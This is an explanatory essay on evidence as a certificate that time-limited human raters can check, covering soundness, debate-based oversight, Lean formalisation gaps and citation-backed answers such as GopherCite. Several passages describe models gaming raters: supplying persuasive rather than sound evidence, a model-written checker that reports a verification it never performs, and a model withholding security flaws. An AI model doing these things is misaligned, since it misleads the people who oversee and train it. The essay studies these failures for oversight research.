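# Evidence as a certificate that a limited checker can verify

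## What makes evidence a certificate

In the theory of computation, a certificate is evidence that lets a checker with little time confirm a claim that the checker could not have worked out alone. The idea matters for artificial intelligence because the companies that build AI models pay people, called raters, to judge the models' answers, and then train the models on those judgments. Raters often face answers that they could not have written themselves, but they have the evidence that comes with the answer, such as a quotation, a citation, a derivation or a proof. Some of this evidence shows whether the answer is right, but some only makes it look right, and a rater in a hurry can easily confuse the two.

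A rater has ten minutes to check one answer. A model has processed a forty-page lease and answered that the tenant may leave after six months, quoting a clause and giving its page number. The *claim* is that the tenant may leave after six months, and whether it is true does not depend on the evidence supplied. The model is the *prover*, which makes the claim and supplies the evidence, and the rater is the *verifier*. The rater cannot read the lease carefully in ten minutes but can turn to the page and compare the wording. That comparison is the *check procedure*, a rule that ends in acceptance or rejection. The ten minutes are the *verification budget*.

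If the wording matches, the rater knows that the clause exists. But a clause thirty pages later may take the right away, so a genuine quotation can pass the check while supporting a false claim. It therefore isn't enough for the rater to know that good evidence passes a check.

Complexity theorists describe a check by two guarantees. It has *completeness* c if the verifier, given honest evidence for a true claim, accepts with probability at least c. It has *soundness* s if the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most s, whatever the prover does. The two must be considered together, because a rater who accepts everything has perfect completeness but no soundness.

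The words "whatever the prover does" cover every piece of evidence a prover might choose, including kinds that nobody has thought of yet. If a rater catches all but three of two hundred false answers, that error rate describes only the evidence that came with those answers, so it doesn't measure soundness. A prover that learns which kind of evidence got through can supply that kind every time. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses a formal definition that makes this explicit. For a true claim, there only needs to be some piece of evidence that the verifier accepts with probability above 2/3, while for a false claim, the probability of acceptance must be below 1/3 for every possible piece of evidence. The thresholds are conventional, since a verifier can push the two probabilities further apart by repeating the check and taking the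 majority verdict.

A *certificate* is evidence that passes a stated check within the budget if the claim is true, and that no prover can supply for a false claim except with small probability. That probability must be small for every individual false claim. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) sets the same requirement for people who review a language model's answers, and contrasts it with methods that limit only the average error over a collection of tasks.

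### One multiplication

The number 8,051 is composite, meaning that it is the product of two smaller whole numbers. Someone trying the primes in order would fail with twenty-two of them before reaching 83, whereas someone given 83 and 97 needs only one multiplication to check the claim. Every composite number has such a pair, so completeness is 1. The probability of accepting a false claim is 0, because no prover, however clever or dishonest, can supply such a pair for a prime number.

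An expert's word alone that 8,051 is composite is not a certificate, because the rater can check only that the expert said so. The expert could say the same of 8,053, which is prime, and that check would still pass. The expert's word may still be good evidence if the expert is usually right.

Yes-or-no problems that work like the factoring example form the class NP. Lecture slides from Princeton University define it through a *certifier*, a procedure C that takes a problem instance s and a string t. The answer for s is yes exactly when C(s, t) returns yes for some t, which is called the certificate, or *witness*. Both the running time of C and the length of t must stay below some polynomial in the length of s, such as its square or cube. In *God provides only a few glimpses of heaven*, Edmonds (2019) summarizes the idea as there being an easy proof whenever the statement is true. The definition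 does not require an easy proof when the answer is no. A prover that fails to produce factors has not shown that a number is prime, and problems with easy proofs of "no" form a separate class, coNP. Programmers use the same idea to guard against bugs. *Certifying Algorithms*, by McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, describes algorithms that deliver an easily checked proof with each output.

### Counting in minutes

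Polynomial time is often the right limit for computer checkers because it excludes checks whose running time explodes as the input grows, but it is far too loose for people. Suppose a rater wants to confirm that a 100-sentence answer never contradicts itself by comparing every pair of sentences. This check is polynomial, since the number of comparisons grows only with the square of the length, but comparing all 4,950 pairs at ten seconds each would take nearly fourteen hours. A rater with ten minutes could compare only sixty pairs.

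A real certificate can have the same problem. *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, by Bowers and Ludäscher, reports a dialogue in which a user asked a model whether N = 474,397,531 is prime. The model first said yes, based on a short program that tried every divisor up to about 21,781, so a sceptic had to trust the model or its code. When pressed further, it gave a Pratt certificate, which consists of the prime factors of N − 1 (here 2, 3, 5 and 251, with 251 appearing three times) and a number a that can exist only if N is prime. Dividing a^(N − 1) by N leaves remainder 1, but dividing a^((N − 1)/p) by N does not, for any of the prime factors p.

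Bowers and Ludäscher write that a sceptic can now do the check on a pocket calculator, which seems optimistic. The usual method, repeated squaring, takes on the order of a hundred multiplications of nine-digit numbers, and the products are too long for most pocket calculators to show. A rater with a few lines of trusted code can finish in seconds. So whether the string serves as a certificate depends on what the verifier can compute. A rater who doesn't know the theorem behind the test must also trust the theorem, but no longer has to trust the prover.

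This is why the budget has to be in units of human effort, such as minutes or a number of checks. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) observe that earlier theory established what a limited judge can decide in principle but didn't count what the judge must read. They come closer to measuring effort by counting the bits the judge inspects. But a bit count still doesn't measure a person's time, because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a check that is easy for an algorithm can be hard for a person, who may lack the attention or the knowledge for it.

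### When the prover picks the evidence

The difference between a certificate and other evidence shows up clearly in Bayes' rule, which tells a rater how far to move on seeing evidence E:

odds after = odds before × P(E, if the claim is true) / P(E, if the claim is false)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. At 8, the evidence multiplies the odds by eight. At 1, it leaves them where they were.

It is easy to misjudge what counts as E. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, an essay now on the website Read the Sequences, gives the example of a coin that lands heads either two times in three or one time in three, with both cases equally likely at the start. A speaker tosses it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses came up heads. Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin is biased towards heads could be almost anything, depending on how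 the speaker chose which tosses to report.

| How the speaker chooses what to report | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a bias towards heads |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed on tosses 4, 6 and 9 beforehand and reports them however they fall | 8 | 89% |
| Reports every head | 1/16 | 6% |
| Reports three heads at random whenever there are at least three | 1.42 | 59% |
| The same, but out of thirty tosses | below 1.001 | 50% |

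The sentence is the same, and true, in every row. In the last two rows the speaker wants to make a case for heads, and the evidence is weak because they can nearly always make one. Thirty tosses will almost certainly contain at least three heads under either bias, so the listener learns almost nothing from hearing about three of them. A model that searches a large literature for three supporting quotations is in much the same position as the speaker with thirty tosses.

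Grünwald and Halpern state in *Updating Probabilities* that a listener may treat "I was told U" as if it were just "U is true" exactly when the probability of being told U is the same in every possible situation where U holds. The third row breaks this condition. If the ten tosses contained only three heads, the speaker had to name those three, but if all ten were heads, the chance of naming those three was one in 120. The report is therefore more likely when the tosses contain few other heads.

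The speaker doesn't need a motive either. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) describes someone who throws a die and announces either "1, 2, 3 or 4" or "3, 4, 5 or 6", flipping a fair coin to choose when both are true. After the first announcement, 1 and 2 each have a probability of 1/3, while 3 and 4 each have a probability of 1/6, because half of the 3s and 4s would have led to the other announcement. A listener might mistakenly give each of the four numbers a probability of 1/4.

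A motivated speaker's argument is still some evidence for the claim. *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* (dkl9, 2023) points out that a convincing argument takes some work to make, and that an ordinary arguer cannot make one for many false claims. The less likely the prover was to produce the evidence for a false claim, the stronger it is. Soundness s bounds the probability that a false claim passes the check. If the check has completeness c, and the prover supplies honest evidence whenever the claim is true, a pass carries a likelihood ratio of at least c/s. With c at 0.9 and s at 0.05, that is a ratio of 18, which raises a probability of 50% to about 95%, and 1% to about 15%. The rater doesn't need to know how the prover chose the evidence, because s already allows for the worst choice.

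*Persuasive evidence* is evidence that makes acceptance more likely but carries no such bound. Its likelihood ratio may be high for the current prover, but it can fall when the prover changes, and training changes a model toward producing whatever raters accept.

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes how this can happen between two programs. Merlin selects a patch of a photograph, and Arthur uses the patch to decide whether the photograph shows a boat or an island. Sea and sky appear equally often in both, but Merlin can settle into sending sea for every boat and sky for every island, and Arthur can learn to read the patches that way. Arthur's answers are then all correct and every patch is real, yet neither patch is evidence of what the photograph shows. The remedy is a second selector, Morgana, that tries to make Arthur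 name the wrong class. Morgana sends sky from a boat photograph, Arthur gets it wrong, and in time Arthur stops drawing conclusions from either patch. For a boat photograph, Merlin then has to send something that only boats have.

Even with an adversarial prover, average scores can make uninformative features look informative. Wäldchen and colleagues construct an example with two classes of seven pictures. The first class has six pictures of a single fish and one of many fruits, and the second has six pictures of a single fruit and one of many fish. If Arthur takes any fish as a sign of the first class and any fruit as a sign of the second, this rule fails on only two of the fourteen pictures. Yet each particular fish occurs once in each class, so on its own it indicates neither. For the picture of many fish, a prover can get the false class accepted every time. *Neural Concept Verifier*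 (2025), which builds on this framework, also warns that uninformative features can score high on both completeness and soundness when a dataset has this lopsided structure.

### The idea enters AI safety

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) first linked raters to complexity classes in *AI safety via debate*. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, and asked which questions training could reach with H as the only source of feedback. If H answers a question q unaided, written H(q), the reachable questions are those in P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. If a model supplies a piece of evidence x for H to check, the question becomes whether there is an x for which H(q, x) returns yes, and the reachable questions are those in NP. Irving and colleagues matched the unaided judge to supervised learning, where a model imitates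 human answers. They matched the judge with a single piece of evidence to reinforcement learning, where a model tries things and a human rewards what works, so a person can reward a backflip that they could not do themselves. Adding a second model that argues against the first lets the judge decide questions in still harder classes, as a later section explains.

The formula "there is an x for which H says yes" describes only true claims if H never says yes to a false one. If H is a credulous human, the formula describes every claim for which some x would convince that human, which can include false claims. Reinforcement learning on the human's verdicts searches for such an x. Since the formula fits persuasion as well as certificates, soundness has to come from the check.

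*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) explicitly assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. The paper notes an exception for questions with very few possible answers, such as yes or no. For example, checking a bare "no" to the question of whether 8,051 is prime is as hard as working out the answer. The paper argues that the assumption holds again if the user also wants an explanation, because explanations are typically easier to evaluate than to produce. If the explanation is the factors 83 and 97, the user can check it by multiplying them. Other explanations can need more care, because the assumption is about the effort of evaluating and doesn't guarantee that the evaluation is correct. A user can easily read a fluent but wrong explanation and form an opinion of it, and that opinion may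 be mistaken.

### Human judgment is not an algorithm

One objection to all of this is that H does not exist. Nobody can write down the program a rater uses to decide that a summary is fair, and Irving and colleagues called their complexity arguments only analogies. They worried that people judge arguments by what they already believe, and that sophisticated arguments may rest on concepts the judge does not have. They thought the approach works above some level of judging ability, and left it to experiments to determine whether people reach that level.

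Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) give the objection a mathematical basis. They model human judgment as an *oracle*, a source that answers queries but whose workings nobody can inspect. Two well-known theorems show that a weak verifier can check any computation that fits in a reasonable amount of memory by questioning a powerful prover, and can check a suitably encoded proof by reading three randomly chosen bits. Neither result holds in general when the computation can consult an oracle, so these theorems don't prove that raters can supervise arbitrarily hard work.

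A claim can still have a witness, and completeness and soundness keep their meanings, when the check consists of a limited number of human judgments, such as whether each sentence of a contract has one clear meaning. In that model, the human's judgments define what is correct, so the human cannot be wrong. Zhang and colleagues instead let the human make mistakes in carrying out a check, which changes the guarantees, as a later section explains.

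An experimenter can also use the definitions to measure soundness error. The experimenter gives a prover a false claim, instructs it to find the most convincing evidence it can, and counts how often raters with a fixed budget accept. Zhang and colleagues ran two such stress tests with a language model as the verifier, and it rejected most of the deliberately wrong defences. Apart from sampling noise, the measured acceptance rate can only understate the true soundness error, since a better prover may find evidence that this one missed.

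## Which claims in ordinary language have short certificates

Raters mostly judge sentences about leases, software, timetables and costs, and seldom judge factorizations. Whether such a sentence has a short certificate depends largely on its logical form. A good way to find out is to ask what a doubter would have to see to settle the matter, which may be a single item or everything.

### Claims that one item can settle

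A claim that something exists has the simplest certificate, which is the thing itself. For "the report discusses flood insurance", the certificate is a page number. For "this program crashes on some inputs", it is one such input, which the rater can feed to the program. The size of the certificate doesn't depend on how hard it was to find, so a crash that took a week of searching may take a second to reproduce. The rater also has to check that the item is of the right kind, because a program that crashes on a photograph has a bug only if someone meant it to accept photographs.

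A counterexample is a short certificate that a general claim is false. For example, naming Denmark refutes the claim that every member of the European Union uses the euro. Naming one country can't confirm a claim like this, although the list of members is short enough to check in full.

A solution to stated constraints takes longer to check. For the claim that six talks fit into two rooms in one afternoon, the certificate is a timetable, which the rater checks against each requirement in turn. Zhang and colleagues use the example of a conference schedule, which they treat as a list of J requirements that must all hold. A rater can check a dozen requirements in a few minutes, but checking four hundred would take more time than the rater has. The timetable also doesn't show that no better one exists, because that is a claim about all the other timetables.

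### A certificate for either answer

Some questions have a short certificate for either answer. McConnell and colleagues open their survey of certifying algorithms with one example, the question of whether a graph is bipartite. A *graph* is a set of points, some of which are joined by lines. It is *bipartite* if the points can be coloured with two colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour.

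Suppose a host with two dining rooms wants to keep quarrelling guests apart. In graph terms, the guests are points, the quarrels are lines between them and the rooms are colours. If the guests can be separated, a seating plan certifies this. If they can't, a few quarrels can prove it without the host having to check every possible plan, of which there are 2^200 for 200 guests. Suppose Ana has quarrelled with Ben, Ben with Cal, Cal with Dee, Dee with Eve, and Eve with Ana. If Ana sits in the first room, Ben must sit in the second, Cal in the first, Dee in the second and Eve in the first, which puts Eve in the same room as Ana. These five quarrels form an *odd cycle*, a closed loop with an odd number of lines, and they rule out every seating plan, wherever the other 195 guests sit.

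A certifying algorithm returns one of the two certificates with its answer. It puts one guest in a room, puts everyone who has quarrelled with that guest in the other room, and continues this way, recording whose quarrel decided each guest's place. Then it checks every quarrel. If two people in the same room have quarrelled, it traces the records back from both of them until both paths reach the same guest, which gives it an odd cycle.

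McConnell and colleagues point out that the user has to understand why an odd cycle rules out a seating plan, but doesn't have to know that an odd cycle exists whenever there is no plan. The first fact is enough to protect the user from a wrong answer. The second gives completeness, which is the designer's responsibility. McConnell and colleagues know of more than a hundred certifying algorithms, and they argue that such programs are also easier to test. An ordinary test needs an input whose correct answer is already known, whereas every run of a certifying program tests it. If the check fails, the user learns that something is wrong, though the fault may lie in the certificate rather than the answer.

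The two certificates can take very different amounts of time to check. If there are 1,000 quarrels among the guests, checking a seating plan means looking up 1,000 pairs, which takes nearly an hour and a half at five seconds each. The cycle from Ana to Eve takes five look-ups. With three dining rooms, a seating plan is still easy to check, but nobody knows a kind of short certificate that could prove, for every guest list without a valid plan, that none exists.

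### Calculations and deductions

The usual certificate for a calculation is the working, which the rater repeats, but sometimes there is a shortcut. To show that 21 is the largest number that divides both 1,071 and 462, a prover can supply three equations: 1,071 = 21 × 51, 462 = 21 × 22, and 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071 = 21. The first two show that 21 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both must also divide 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071, which is 21, so it can't be larger than 21. The rater doesn't have to know how the prover found the 7 and the 3.

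Other shortcuts are weaker than they look. McConnell and colleagues trace the idea of certifying a result back to al-Khwarizmi, whose book on algebra describes a partial check for multiplication. Casting out nines, a familiar partial check, adds up the digits of each number until a single digit remains. For 83 × 97, the factors reduce to 2 and 7, whose product, 14, reduces to 5. The correct answer, 8,051, also reduces to 5, but so does the wrong answer 8,501. The check catches most random slips but misses every answer that has the right digits in the wrong order, so its soundness error is 1.

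The steps of a deduction certify its conclusion only for someone who accepts the premises. Bowers and Ludäscher illustrate this with an American court case, *Acheson Hotels v. Laufer*. The question was whether a woman who tests websites for disability access could sue a hotel where she never meant to stay. A model turned 164 pages of briefs into a map of 40 arguments, with 52 attacks and 40 supports between them. A rater can check that a given argument appears in a given brief. But the two sides drew opposite conclusions from the same earlier ruling on what counts as a concrete injury, so there was no agreed premise to start from. Bowers and Ludäscher therefore treat the map only as evidence that a legal position is defensible, not that it is right.

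### Many parts, or no part to point to

When "and" joins several claims, the certificate has to cover all of them, so its length grows with the number of parts. Adding parts doesn't weaken the guarantee against accepting a false conjunction, but it does weaken the guarantee of accepting a true one. A false conjunction contains at least one false part. If each check passes a false part with probability at most 5%, a rater who requires every check to succeed will accept a false conjunction with probability at most 5%, however many parts it has. But if each true part passes with probability 98%, independently of the others, twenty true parts all pass only about 67% of the time, so the same rater will reject about a third of entirely correct answers of that length. When "or" joins the claims, a certificate for any one of them is enough.

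Absences, aggregates and forecasts generally have no short witness. The evidence that a contract never mentions subletting is the whole contract, and a search for "sublet" would miss a clause about "assigning the tenancy". An aggregate such as "most of the reviews are favourable" depends on all the reviews, and the few favourable ones a prover picks could be in the minority. The facts that would decide a forecast don't exist yet, so a rater can check only the figures and reasoning behind it. A theorem sometimes lets a prover establish an absence by showing something that is present, as the odd cycle does for seating plans, but few claims in ordinary language come with such a theorem.

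### Formal proof

Proof assistants give the strongest certificates for deductions. Lean, a widely used one, is a programming language in which an author can write both a theorem and its proof. A small program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. A rater who couldn't follow the argument can still run the check. In the dialogue about the prime number 474,397,531, the model eventually supplied a Lean project that also proved the theorems behind the Pratt certificate, so the sceptic no longer had to take those theorems on trust.

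Lean establishes that the formal statement is true, but somebody still has to confirm that it matches the original claim, which was an ordinary sentence. The two can easily differ. In a table in Bowers and Ludäscher's paper, the question of whether 474,397,531 is prime is missing the first digit, and the resulting number, 74,397,531, is divisible by 3. The Lean proof about 474,397,531 is still correct, and no proof assistant would detect the error.

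Mismatches in meaning are harder to spot. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) takes the sentence "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum" and gives three plausible Lean versions. The faithful one adds that the set is not empty, which a mathematician would take for granted. Another omits that condition and is false, since a function on the empty set has no values and hence no maximum. Lean offers some protection against this error, because nobody can prove a false statement in it. The third version is trivially true. It states only that for each point there is some point where the function is at least as large, and that can be the same point. Lean would accept a one-line proof of this, and a rater who checked only that Lean accepted the proof would think that a real theorem had been proved. In a pilot study on graduate-level analysis, 19% of the formalizations from a leading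 automatic translator differed from the original meaning in at least one way.

Successful compilation is an even weaker sign. Lean will compile a statement whose proof is just the word "sorry", a placeholder for a missing proof. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) uses this placeholder to test the translation of statements separately from their proofs. Its 227 statements come from four university textbooks, and each may have several faithful translations, so a checker can't just compare the output with a model answer. The benchmark also flags 18 statements as false as written or as having lost context during extraction. A literal translation of these would be wrong or unprovable.

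*FaithSieve* (2026) turns the comparison into a list of questions. Are the objects, domains and constants the same? Do "for every" and "there is" come in the same order? Does the implication run in the same direction, and is every "not" still there? Is the formal statement just a wrapper around something trivial? *FaithSieve* uses a language model to answer these questions, so the answers aren't guaranteed to be correct, but a person who knows both languages could work through the same list.

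#### OpenAI's October release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised Lean versions of "many of the proofs", with more to follow. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to repository figures reported in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

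Where there is no Lean proof, somebody has to read the argument. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of their release because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised fourteen more. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the more than half that lack a Lean check. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Even an expert may be unable to follow the argument.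 Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who couldn't make sense of a paper that solved a favourite problem.

A Lean proof doesn't necessarily show that the accompanying paper is correct either. In September OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. The model spent about 88 hours on the solution and another 17 on formalization and verification, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. But *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) found that the Lean code is not a faithful translation of the paper. One estimate in the paper is stronger than the corresponding Lean result, and the Lean code often puts stronger conditions on the derivatives of the functions involved. Anders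 Hansen, who led the team, thinks the problem is unlikely to be fatal. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, he said that the Lean code accurately reflects a solution but the paper contains something else. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

If Hansen is right, the Lean code can certify the theorem without checking the written proof. This may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it matters to anyone who wants to build on a lemma from the paper, because the lemma may be false as written. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) therefore treats fidelity to the written argument as a separate requirement. Its method splits a written proof into segments and formalizes each one, rather than looking for any proof of the final statement. The paper demonstrates the method only on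 Euclidean geometry.

Originality is a separate claim from correctness. In August, OpenAI released ten results, and its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the model formalized all of them in Lean. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without proper citation. Lean can't detect this because it checks only whether the steps are valid.

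### What every certificate takes for granted

A certificate moves trust from the prover to a few starting points that the rater accepts without further evidence, such as agreed definitions. For example, whether a timetable has a "conflict" may depend on whether the word covers a speaker who finishes in one building at noon and starts in another at noon. Zhang and colleagues restrict their guarantees to statements that are definitely true or false, and in their protocol a question that only asks for clarification doesn't count as evidence. Such a question can still be worth asking, because the rater can't check a claim without knowing what it is.

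The rater also needs a source that the prover can't alter. The odd cycle shows that no seating plan can satisfy the host's list of quarrels. If Ben and Cal have made up since the list was written, the certificate is still valid for that list, but it no longer shows that the guests can't be seated. A model that supplies both the timetable and the record of when the speakers are free can make the two match, so the rater should get the record from the speakers.

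McConnell and colleagues want checkers simple enough that someone can write a trustworthy version, perhaps in a different programming language, and perhaps even prove it correct. A checker that the prover writes needs particular care. In the *Acheson Hotels* dialogue, the user asked the model for code to verify its map of the arguments. The code checks that every attack connects two arguments on the list, but it also prints "Temporal consistency verified" without comparing any dates, so that message would appear whatever order the briefs had come in. Bowers and Ludäscher invite curious readers to examine whether they can trust the check.

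Finally, the rater has to be able to see the evidence. On 26 October OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies particle physics, but left the 1,147-page proof with a committee of five physicists. The proof may be correct, but until the committee releases it, everyone else has to rely on OpenAI's claim.

### A five-sentence answer

Suppose a charity wants to hire a hall for a training day on 14 May. It gives a model the hall's terms, the prices and a list of when the speakers are free. The model replies:

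> The hall's terms allow free cancellation up to 14 days before the event, so you can cancel on 30 April at no cost. The six talks fit into the hall's two rooms in one afternoon, as the attached timetable shows. The hall, lunch and printing for 48 people come to £1,684. No other hall in town is cheaper that day. About 40 people will come.

The five sentences contain six claims because the last sentence makes two. The times below, in minutes, are rough estimates for a rater who has the documents open.

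| Claim | Certificate | Check | Minutes | What stays unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The terms allow free cancellation up to 14 days before | The clause and its number | Compare it with the hall's own copy | 1 | That no other clause limits it |
| Cancelling on 30 April costs nothing | The clause and the date of the event | Count the days and see what the clause covers | 1 | That the caterer and the printer charge nothing |
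| The talks fit into two rooms in one afternoon | The timetable | Look for missing talks, double bookings and absent speakers | 3 | That the speakers will keep to their plans |
| The total is £1,684 | £640 + 48 × £17.50 + 48 × £4.25 | Compare the prices and redo the sum | 2 | That the list of costs is complete |
| No other hall is cheaper that day | Nothing short, only quotes from every hall | Contact every hall | 60 or more | That the list of halls is complete |
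| About 40 people will come | None before the day | Look at attendance in earlier years | 5 | The forecast itself |

The date in the second claim is right, since 30 April is exactly 14 days before the event. But the clause covers only the hall, and the answer contains no evidence about lunch or printing, so "at no cost" doesn't follow. The rater should reject the sentence as written, or ask for the narrower claim that the charity would owe the hall nothing.

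Checking the first four sentences takes about seven minutes, so a rater with ten minutes has about three left. That is far too little time to confirm that no other hall is cheaper, but it might be enough to find one lower quote, which would refute the claim. If the rater finds none, the claim remains about as uncertain as before.

### Is checking easier than producing?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, offers a counterexample to the intuition, on which Leike and colleagues rely, that checking work is easier than doing it. It is easy to write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it halts. Wentworth thinks the intuition comes from looking at problems in NP, where checking is easy by definition, so the pattern would tell us little about other problems.

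The producer in this example hands over a program and no evidence, but someone who writes a program that halts generally knows why it does and can explain it. A rater could accept only programs with no loops and no functions that call themselves, and send everything else back. This rater would reject many programs that halt, but would never accept one that runs forever. The rule sacrifices completeness but not soundness, and the loss is tolerable if the producer can easily try again.

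Checking evidence can't be harder than deciding a question unaided, because the checker can ignore the evidence and run any procedure that settles the question. But a rater may be unable to run that procedure, and the argument leaves open how often checking is easier. For computer programs, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, in *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, make precise the popular belief that finding correct assertions about a program is harder than checking assertions someone has supplied, and they prove a version of it. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide nontrivial questions about the behaviour of all programs. They also prove a version of this theorem that applies to checking as well as finding, so checking can be easier and still have no procedure that always works.

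Wentworth's objection is stronger when the claim is that something has no flaw. A model that reports a security hole in software can demonstrate the attack, but a claim that the software is secure covers every possible attack and may have no short certificate. Asking the model for holes and fixing each one until the reports stop would not prove the software secure, because the reports would also stop if the model failed to find the remaining holes or withheld them.

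Defenders of the intuition answer that delegation can work without perfect checking. Reviewers miss some errors in papers and some cases of fraud, but a decent chance of being caught still changes what people do. Defenders also point to contests for deceptive code, where outsiders can apparently recognize the trick fairly quickly once someone points it out. A sceptic can respond that flaws nobody notices never become examples, so the shortage of known examples is weak evidence. Researchers can test this part of the dispute by planting flaws in software, having someone point them out, and measuring whether reviewers can confirm them in an hour, in ten hours or not at all.

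Even with a full formal proof of security, the rater would face the same problem as Lean users. Someone has to write down what "secure" means for this program, and for a large piece of outsourced software that can take as much work as writing the code. If the specification omits a kind of attack, the software can be vulnerable to it even though the proof is correct.

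## What a verified quotation proves and what it leaves to the reader

Few answers come with a formal proof, but many come with a quotation, and a program can check whether a quotation is genuine. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a system built around this check at DeepMind. GopherCite is several generations old, but it shows clearly which part of checking an answer a program can do and which part is left to a person.

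### How GopherCite answers a question

GopherCite sends the user's question to Google Search and passes the resulting pages to Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model. The model writes a single string in a fixed format that marks the claim, the page title and the quote. For a question about the cartoon Scooby-Doo, the claim was "A Great Dane dog" and the quote was a sentence mentioning the "talking Great Dane named Scooby-Doo".

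The program uses the markers to find where the quote begins, and from there it can restrict the model to text that appears word for word on the page. The model copied its quotes perfectly about 75% of the time without this restriction, but with it the model can't misquote the page unless the program has a bug. The soundness error is therefore zero for the narrow claim that these words appear on this page.

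The model writes its claim first and then picks a quote to fit it. Menick and colleagues don't try to guarantee that the quote is the reason for the claim.

Human raters do the remaining checks, using the claim, the title and the quote. They judge whether the answer is *plausible*, meaning that it would be a reasonable reply in a conversation, and whether it is *supported*, meaning that the quote is enough to convince them that the whole answer is true, without further information. An answer can have either property without the other. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit with seeds on the outside, and quoted a page containing the same statement. Raters marked this answer as supported but not plausible.

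To train GopherCite, the researchers first prompted Gopher with a few examples, kept about 5,000 answers that contractors had rated highly, and trained Gopher further on those answers. They then used 33,242 pairs of answers that raters had compared to train a smaller *reward model*, which predicts which answer people would prefer. In *reranking*, GopherCite writes as many as 64 answers and returns the one with the highest predicted score. The researchers also trained GopherCite by reinforcement learning, with the predicted score as the reward. In *abstention*, GopherCite replies "I don't know" when the score is below a minimum set by the researchers.

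The reward model and the rater both get only the quote, not the rest of the page, so a quote can score as well as any other even if the next paragraph contradicts it.

The table gives the share of answers that raters found both plausible and supported. The factual questions come from the Natural Questions set, and the requests for explanations come from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. The margins of error are six to eight points for the first four rows.

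| Version of GopherCite | 115 factual questions | 121 requests for explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on good examples, one answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Trained on good examples, with reranking | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, with reranking | 74.8% | 66.9% |
| With abstention, attempting 70% of questions | over 90% | over 80% |

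The correct answers supplied with the factual questions scored 83.5% with the paragraphs that human annotators had picked as evidence. When the researchers paired these answers with a random sentence from the same article, the score fell to 3.5%. The raters were evidently judging the evidence, not just approving answers they believed.

### Supported and false

Menick and colleagues also tried GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported. In a separate evaluation, raters judged the same answers without the quotes, next to a list of correct and incorrect answers, and found 22.4% truthful. So at least 36.9% of the answers were rated plausible and supported but not truthful. For example, asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted an article that mentions the company's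 slogan.

The raters' comments suggest that they knew such answers weren't literally true. Menick and colleagues point out that the format encourages the error. If no page states that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings, there is nothing to quote in support of the true answer, but the slogan can be quoted to support the false one.

OpenAI had already built a similar system, which Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) describe in *WebGPT*. Their model writes its own search queries, follows links and collects quotes, which the software records only if the text is on the current page. It then writes its answer from the quotes. Raters preferred the best version's answers 56% of the time when comparing them with answers from people using the same browser. On TruthfulQA, 75% of its answers were true, and 54% were both true and informative. Nakano and colleagues think a preference for reliable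 sources helped, since they had asked for trustworthy references and the search engine also filters its results. Even so, the model once relied on an unreliable page and answered that a wish can come true "by the power of thought".

### Four links between a quotation and the truth

Suppose a resident asks a model whether lower speed limits would make their town safer. The model replies that injuries on Mill Road fell by 40% after the council lowered the limit there, and it quotes a council report: "Mill Road recorded 20 injuries in the year before the change and 12 in the year after." Four links must hold for the quotation to establish the claim.

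| Link | What would break it | Who can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The quote exists | The report doesn't contain these words | A program with its own copy of the report |
| The quote is in context | The next paragraph mentions that Mill Road was closed for half of the second year | A rater, but only for the text nearby |
| The quote entails the claim | The figures are 20 and 15, a fall of 25% | A rater, in about a minute |
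| The source is right | The council missed injuries that nobody reported | Neither of them, from the quotation alone |

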